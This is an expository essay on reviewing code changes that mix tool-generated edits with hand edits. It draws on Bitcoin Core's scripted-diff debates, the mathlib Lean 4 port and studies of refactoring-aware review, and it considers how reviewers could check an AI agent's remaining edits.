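Nobody in the 2026 discussion had measured how closely people read. maflcko and l0rinc said they hoped furszy was wrong. m3dwards, who supported furszy's proposal, thought it unrealistic to change the habits of all current and future reviewers, and added that even a careful reader can miss things.

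In *scripted-diff*, theStack (2025) used a script to rename some constants in a test. A reviewer welcomed the script for the reason furszy gave, that people would not have to verify each change by hand. One comment can't show what most reviewers do, and finding out would take controlled studies.

Even if maflcko is right, a successful replay spares the reviewer from looking for edits that the script didn't make. The reviewer still has to consider whether the script should have changed each place, and whether it missed any.

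### A script that reproduced its own mistake

Two months before the dispute, a rejected pull request had shown how a replay can match and the code still be wrong. Bortlesboat (2026), in *scripted-diff*, wanted to change how Bitcoin Core's tests compare values. Many of them used Python's plain `assert x == y`, which stops the test if the two values differ. The project's own function, `assert_equal(x, y)`, does the same but gives a more useful error message. Bortlesboat's script made 110 conversions, including this one:

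```python
# before
assert all([tx["amount"] == 25 for tx in unspents])

# after
assert_equal(all([tx["amount"], 25 for tx in unspents]))
```

The old line checks that every amount in a list is 25. Its `==` is inside a larger expression, but the script treated everything before the `==` as one value and everything after it as the other, so the new line isn't valid Python.

Bortlesboat had reported that the script reproduced the diff exactly. A replay compares the script's output with the submitted code, and here both contained the same broken line. A match proves that the edits came from the script, but not that they are correct, because the commit's author supplies both the script and the diff, and the replay has no independent version of the correct code to compare them with.

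l0rinc found the broken line in the diff. Bortlesboat then made the script skip any line containing the word `for`, which reduced the conversions to 83, and added further exceptions. l0rinc objected that the script had become too complicated to give a reviewer any confidence. Running the tests also exposed a mistake that was not in any of the converted lines. Six files now called `assert_equal` without importing it, that is, without the line that makes the function available to them. l0rinc listed 12 failed test runs.

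At l0rinc's suggestion, Bortlesboat split the work into 17 conversions by hand and 72 with a much simpler script. The manual remainder was about 19% of the conversions, but it touched 14 of the 30 files (47%) and made up one of the two commits (50%), so the choice of unit matters as much here as in Google's Arm migration. A maintainer closed the pull request the same day, explaining that contributors must run the tests first and that the project rarely accepts trivial refactorings from newcomers.

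The split made the script easier to trust but left a larger remainder. Bortlesboat's earlier script made more of the conversions but needed a list of exceptions that a reviewer had to think through. A team that tries to minimize the remainder can end up with rules that are harder to review than the edits they replace.

### Making the hand edits first

l0rinc then wrote a replacement, in a pull request also titled *test* (2026). It has six hand-written commits followed by one scripted commit. The first six add the missing imports and rewrite the lines that a simple script would misread, and the script converts the rest.

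The hand edits are committed before the script runs, because using them to complete the script's changes afterwards would leave a broken version in the history. An import added early is harmless while unused, so the tests can pass after every commit. Nobody edits the script's output afterwards, so the replayed edits reach the finished code unchanged.

An agent could work in the same order when the necessary repairs can be made in advance, but often they can't. In a Java upgrade, for example, code that calls functions from a library's new version can't work until the tool has installed that version.

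maflcko's review of the hand-written commits turned up a real mistake. One test required that either a transaction's weight was above zero or its fee was zero:

```python
# before
assert x['weight'] > 0 or x['fee'] == 0

# after
assert x['weight'] > 0 or not x['fee']
```

In Python, `not x['fee']` is true if the fee is either zero or `None` (no value), so the new test would accept a missing fee, which the old one would have rejected. l0rinc first replied that the program always supplies a fee. maflcko answered that tests should catch this kind of error, and l0rinc changed the line.

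A reviewer could find this mistake from the hand-written commit alone. The reason for the edit was harder to see there, because l0rinc made it only to remove an `==` that interfered with the script. maflcko saw no benefit in making the line harder to read. Someone who reviews a remainder without the script may therefore catch an error but not understand why the author changed the line, or whether a simpler edit would have worked.

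The hand edits also uncovered an older bug. A shared test file checked whether `len(["errors"])` was zero, but that list always contains one item, so the condition could never be true. A script that only rewrote comparisons would have carried the bug into the new code.

### Typed operations in place of scripts

furszy proposed replacing shell scripts with a short list of typed operations, each with a fixed name and a fixed set of details to fill in. One operation would replace text and the other would move or rename a file. In furszy's example, a rename looks like this:

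```text
-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
RENAME word DB_LOAD_OK DBErrors::LOAD_OK src/**/*.cpp src/**/*.h
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The details are the kind of match, the old name, the new name and the files to search. The kind of match can be `word`, which matches only whole names, `literal`, which matches an exact piece of text, or `regex`, which matches a pattern. Using `word` would have prevented the fault in the script that added `total_`.

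The check would treat these lines as data. It would confirm that each operation has the right details, then make the edits with its own Python code, which the project would already have reviewed. Bloomberg's records and templates divide the work similarly. Reviewers would no longer need to know the options of several shell tools, and the results should not depend on the operating system.

furszy had also considered clang-rename, a tool that renames things in C++ code by using its syntax tree. It could have handled about 74% of the past scripted commits, but not file moves or edits to other languages.

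The typed operations also have gaps. furszy estimated that they would cover all but about five of some 400 past commits, but maflcko noted that the draft could not delete whole lines or replace text spanning several lines. By furszy's count, about 20 commits deleted something, so the estimate of five is right only if most of those commits removed part of a line, which an ordinary replacement can do.

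maflcko also doubted that a restriction would have the intended effect. Authors of more complicated changes might still write shell scripts and put them in the commit message, leaving reviewers to run them by hand. maflcko suggested offering the simple operations as an optional tool. Most authors would probably use it, and the few remaining shell scripts would stand out and get a closer look. furszy was open to this but preferred to start with strict rules and relax them if necessary.

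Typed operations would limit what a script can do but would not make its edits correct. Bortlesboat's first pattern would presumably have produced the same invalid line in `regex` mode, and the replay would again have matched.

The contributors broadly agreed that they would welcome extra checks that took little effort, but the discussion in May ended without a decision on the proposal. By 17 June, furszy had drafted the new system but had not submitted it, and was thinking of submitting parts of it separately.

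### The mathlib port

The volunteers who maintain mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, divided their work in a similar way on a larger scale. Lean is a programming language that can check whether a proof is valid. Lean 4 could not read files written for Lean 3, so the volunteers had to translate the whole library.

A program called Mathport translated each file, and people fixed the errors it left. They committed the machine's translation and their own repairs separately, and marked departures from the original with comments that began "porting note". The project also published Mathport's output for the whole library, so anyone could compare T(P), the code as the tool left it, with the finished file.

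The repairs were needed to complete the tool's work, since a file with errors was of no use until someone fixed them. Replaying a Bitcoin Core script confirms only that the script produced the change. The volunteers could also check correctness, because Lean accepts a proof only if it is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so reviewers could concentrate on whether a repair had changed a definition or the statement of a theorem.

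A full run of Mathport took several hours, but people's time was still the main constraint. Morrison (2022), in *mathlib4 porting status*, assumed that each file would need its own pull request, taking three days, which Morrison suspected was optimistic. Files must be ported after the files they depend on, so a chain of 75 would take about eight months. Another contributor soon found a chain of 162. Morrison asked for many more people to help with the port and learn to review it.

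## Experiments on reviewing a change with the mechanical edits removed

The Bitcoin Core contributors who argued about how closely people read scripted diffs had no measurements to settle it. Researchers have studied similar questions for over a decade, but there seems to be no published experiment in which reviewers judged an AI-written remainder after a deterministic tool had made the other edits. The closest studies use human-written changes and treat the refactorings in them as the part a reviewer might set aside.

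### Tools that set refactorings aside

Ge, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) consulted 35 developers for *Refactoring-aware code review*. Thirty-three of them thought that refactorings can slow down the review of other edits, according to *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021). The team also built ReviewFactor, an add-on for the code editor Eclipse that detects five types of refactoring, including renamed and moved methods. The reviewer reads the other edits first and the refactorings afterwards.

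ReviewFactor found refactorings in 39% of the commits in two open-source projects, but they made up only 4.6% of the changed lines. Removing them would leave about 95% of the changed lines to review. A migration has far more repeated edits than the ordinary commits in these projects, so this figure is weak evidence of how much review work a migration tool could save.

ReviewFactor was wrong about roughly one in 13 of the refactorings it reported. A reviewer can catch these errors only by reading the refactorings later. The results cover developers' opinions and the detector's accuracy, but don't show whether people find more defects when they read only the other edits.

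Brito and Valente tested their own tool, RAID, in daily work. RAID adds a button to GitHub's diff wherever its detector finds a refactoring. If a programmer has moved and edited a function, the button opens a window that lines up the old and new versions and highlights only the lines that differ. These lines are what remains of the change once the mechanical move is removed.

Eight professional developers used RAID for three months in 2020, during which their teams opened 325 pull requests. The median number of changed lines displayed fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved functions, and from 113 to 55 when a programmer had taken code out of one function to make a new one.

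Brito and Valente calculated these savings from the diffs. They didn't count defects or false alarms, or compare review times with and without RAID. In a survey, all eight developers called RAID an improvement on GitHub's usual diff, which is some evidence that it made reviewing feel easier. However, they often ignored it. Reviewers clicked on only 13% of the buttons for the most common refactoring, a change to a function's signature (its name and the values it accepts).

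Brito and Valente also checked the moves and extractions by hand and found that 10 of them (13.2%) were false detections. RAID leaves the full diff on the page, where a reviewer may notice a false detection. *RefactorInsight* (Kurbatova, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that instead collapses refactored methods into a short description, which the reviewer can expand. The published evaluation measured only the tool's speed.

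A more recent tool, *CG-Diff* (2026), organises a change by which functions call each other. Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with it and one with GitHub, then answered questions such as how confident they were that they had seen most of the changes. A qualitative study this small can show how people move through a diff, but it can't establish how many defects they miss.

### Splitting a mixed change into parts

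In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) ran an experiment on changes that combined several purposes, such as a bug fix and a cleanup. Their program groups two changed lines together if one can affect the other's value, if both were edited in a similar way, or if both changed only in layout.

Eighteen computer science students each reviewed 12 changes from open-source Java projects, six arranged by file, as usual, and six arranged by the program's groups. The researchers swapped the arrangements between two sets of students, so that each change appeared both ways. For each change, the students answered questions about what it did and whether anything was wrong with it.

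The students' average score rose from 7.94 to 9.40 when the program had split the changes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment found no significant time saving, and average time rose from 35.9 to 40.6 minutes. The scores mainly measure understanding, and no student had to judge one part of a change without seeing the others. Tao and Kim also used only changes that their program had split the way people would, as it did for 54 of 78. A tool that splits changes badly might confuse reviewers.

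One of the changes contained this bug, from the build tool Ant:

```java
// before
public void setForce(boolean force) {
    this.forceOverwrite = force;
}

// after
public void setForce(boolean forceOverwrite) {
    this.forceOverwrite = force;
}
```

A programmer renamed a method's parameter but forgot to update the line that used it, so the method ignored the value it received. The tests passed, and the programmer found the mistake later. A refactoring engine would normally have updated both lines. But if a detector had recognised the renamed parameter and collapsed the method in the review, the reviewer would not have seen the bug. Reviewers can therefore more safely skip a refactoring that a tool applied or a replay check reproduced than one that a detector only recognised in a person's or an agent's edit.

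Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, counted defects directly. They randomly divided 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students into two equal groups. Everyone reviewed the same two changes to a small Java arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring that moved a method's logic into a parent class. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. One group received both changes in a single pull request, and the other received a separate pull request for each.

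| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting the change had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms, where a reviewer reports a defect that isn't there, was statistically significant. That result rests on seven comments, and the researchers tested several measures without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. The participants' answers about the purpose of the changes showed no significant difference.

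The experiment was too small to show that splitting has no effect on finding defects. The groups found 48% and 40% of the planted defects. An experiment with three defects per person would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, even if every defect counted as an independent test.

Screen recordings suggest a reason for the fewer false alarms. Reviewers with two pull requests more often opened related files before judging an edit. One reviewer in the other group wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Someone reading a remainder could make the same kind of mistake, so they need access to the rest of the program. However, both groups reviewed the refactoring, so the experiment tested the effect of separating it from the other edits, not of removing it from review.

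Di Biase and colleagues also describe a 2006 eye-tracking experiment that gives a reason not to remove the mechanical edits altogether. Reviewers who spent too little time scanning all the code before studying the details took longer to find defects, and a 2012 replication had similar results. In a large migration, a reviewer could scan the rule and a few of its edits before turning to the remainder, though nobody appears to have tested whether this helps in the same way.

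### Why refactorings take longer to review

Field studies show which reviews take longer in practice, although they can't isolate the cause as an experiment can. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (AlOmar, AlRubaye and colleagues, 2021) compared 161 reviews of refactorings at Xerox with 161 reviews of other changes by the same developers to the same parts of the software. The refactoring reviews took significantly longer and involved more discussion.

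The researchers then surveyed 24 Xerox developers about the difficulties of reviewing refactorings:

- 17 were concerned about breaking features that already worked.
- 14 found it hard to judge the effect on the quality of the code.
- 11 complained of inadequate documentation.
- 10 had trouble understanding why the author had refactored the code.
- 6 had trouble understanding how the author had done it.

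Developers often refactor by hand, for instance by cutting a method from one class and pasting it into another, and reviewers treat the result like any other edit. This may explain the most common worry, even though refactorings aren't supposed to change behaviour. A deterministic tool and a replay check could relieve some of this worry, but they wouldn't show why somebody wanted the change.

AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen (2022), in *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes*, made a similar comparison in OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud services, using 5,505 reviews of refactorings and 5,505 reviews of other changes. The median refactoring review lasted more than twice as long as the median review of other changes, and the median number of comments was nine, compared with six. But the refactorings were also much larger, with a median of 114 lines added or deleted,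 compared with 11. The comparison doesn't adjust for size, so much of the extra time may be due to the larger changes.

In some of the 384 longer OpenStack reviews that were read closely, reviewers asked authors to separate refactorings from other edits, because mixing them can hide errors. Other reviews took a long time because nobody responded for days or months, so review duration isn't a good measure of reading effort.

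*Deciphering Refactoring Branch Dynamics in Modern Code Review* (2024), by contrast, analysed 2,154 reviews from the Qt software project. It found that refactorings in a dedicated "Refactor" branch, a separate line of development, took significantly less time to resolve, even though developers documented their intentions less. Separating the refactorings could have made them easier to review, but the branch may also have contained simpler changes, or its reviewers may have looked less closely.

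### Reviews of AI-written changes

Human developers also make mixed changes. *Refactoring Runaway* reports that they included refactorings in their fixes for reported issues more often than agents did. The experiments on human changes are therefore relevant to agents' work, but they can't show whether people read an agent's edits differently.

Recent research on AI-written pull requests mostly examines records of past reviews. For example, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to more faults in the code, less trust from reviewers, or agents misunderstanding the comments.

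*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks for defects that got through review at one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than in the week after any other. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, which suggests that people using AI were simply submitting more work. Adjusting for this reduced the excess of bug fixes to 0.3 points, well within what chance could produce. The study couldn't link bug fixes to the earlier pull requests, so it is weak evidence about how many defects the reviewers missed.

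*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, has the same difficulty because nobody knows which of the pull requests contained defects. It recommends planting known defects in realistic pull requests, as di Biase and colleagues did on a small scale.

An experiment could test review of the remainder directly by comparing three groups of reviewers. One group would review the complete mixed diff, another would review the mechanical part and the remainder separately, and a third would see only the remainder. The planted defects should include some that are visible in the agent's edits alone, some that arise from a combination of the tool's and the agent's edits, and some caused by the omission of a necessary edit. If every defect were visible in the remainder alone, the results would make hiding the mechanical part look safer than it is.

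### What a reviewer of the remainder needs

Four pieces of information could replace most of the hidden edits, but they are not equally useful for finding every mistake. The timeout example shows this, where an agent multiplies a constant that the tool has already converted to milliseconds.

| Information | What it contains in the example | Does it help to find the double conversion? |
|---|---|---|
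| The code after the tool ran | `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30000` | Yes, if the reviewer looks up the constant |
| The rule | Instructions to multiply the numbers in calls and in the constant's definition | Yes, because it implies that the constant is already in milliseconds |
| The places the tool skipped | Three calls that pass a name instead of a number | No, because it makes the call with the constant look unfinished |
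| The reason for the hand edit | For example, "`DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` is in seconds" | Yes, if the reviewer checks the claim against the converted code |

The reviewer has to look up the constant in T(P), the code as the tool left it. In the version from before the migration, the constant is still 30, which makes the agent's multiplication look correct. The remainder's diff should therefore start from T(P), and any link to a definition should open that version too.

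If nobody saved T(P), a program may be able to reconstruct something similar. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) describes ChgCutter, which takes a finished change, builds an intermediate version of the program containing only one related group of edits, and selects the tests that apply to that version. In a user study, engineers at PayPal found ChgCutter helpful for understanding and checking mixed changes.

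The rule is quick to read and may prompt the reviewer to look up the constant. The reviewer needs the rule itself, because a summary such as "converts time limits to milliseconds" omits the fact that the tool changed definitions as well as calls.

The list of skipped places is misleading in this case, but it can expose a missing edit, as the list of places could in Google's ID migrations. If the agent had forgotten one of the calls that pass `wait`, the list would still include that call. The list should also give the tool's reason for skipping each place. A reviewer who reads "the limit is not a plain number" knows to find out where the value comes from, but one who reads "not converted" could think the place still needs converting.

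A reason for a hand edit is useful only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "The new library expects milliseconds" is true of all three of the agent's edits, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the mistaken one, but the reviewer can disprove "`DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` is in seconds" by looking at one line. The reconstruction of the 2009 video game showed that agents can write convincing explanations for bad edits, so each reason should cite the line of code that supports it.

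Developers often leave this information out. At Xerox, 21 of the developers told reviewers why they had refactored the code, but only 8 named the refactorings they had made. AlOmar and colleagues recommended that developers describe every refactoring under three headings: intent, instruction and impact. A system that combines a tool with an agent could fill in the instruction automatically, because it already has the rule.

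The system could also show the reviewer the few mechanical edits relevant to each hand edit. Tao and Kim's program groups lines by whether one affects another's value, regardless of who wrote them. For the timeout program, this method should put the constant's definition next to the call that multiplies it. The reviewer would then read four edits instead of 44 and see `30000` and `* 1000` together.

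### Whether a small remainder is a safe one

A small remainder takes less time to read, but its size doesn't limit the damage it can do. One of Tao and Kim's examples is a 64-line change to the chart library JFreeChart. One line added a missing pair of parentheses to a condition, which could give the opposite result without them. The commit message didn't mention this fix.

Long diffs can also contain very little to judge. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) gives an example from HikariCP, a Java library for database connections, in which nearly 40 lines appear to have changed, although the programmer had just reversed one condition and moved a block of code. A reviewer who knew this could concentrate on the condition, but would still have to decide whether reversing it was right.

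The effects of an edit can also reach code outside the diff. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) reports 1,455 complete results from language models refactoring single files in 15 Java projects. In 106 of them (7.3%), an automated check found that the new version broke at least one piece of code that called it. The study classed 93.8% of the results as high risk, but this was a cautious warning based on the type of edit. Of the 65 results with conclusive tests, 60 passed, including 50 classed as high risk.

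Difficult edits also tend to collect in the remainder, because a deterministic tool takes the ones that a rule can describe. Suppose an agent makes 50 edits, of which 5 are wrong. Thirty of the edits follow a common pattern and include only 1 of the mistakes. If the team writes a correct rule for those 30, the remainder shrinks to 20 edits but still contains 4 mistakes. The share of the agent's edits that are wrong doubles from 10% to 20%. The change as a whole is safer than before, but a reviewer would be wrong to check the smaller remainder less carefully.

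Supporters of the split can reply that it gives a reviewer more time for each of those edits. Someone with 30 minutes to review 600 lines has 3 seconds per line. If only 60 lines need close reading, that becomes 30 seconds, which might be enough to find faults they would otherwise miss. The density of mistakes would then be an argument for the split, because reviewers would spend their time where the mistakes are.

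The evidence for this reply is mixed. The students in Tao and Kim's study understood split changes better. Di Biase and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, which found that people review small changes significantly better than large ones. But reviewing a small part of a large change differs from reviewing a small, complete change, because the reviewer may have to account for hundreds of hidden edits. In di Biase and colleagues' own experiment, reviewers with separate pull requests found slightly fewer defects, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

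Extra time also helps only with faults the reviewer has enough information to recognise. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice a missing pair of parentheses, but a reviewer who sees neither the rule nor the constant's definition cannot find the double conversion, however long they look.
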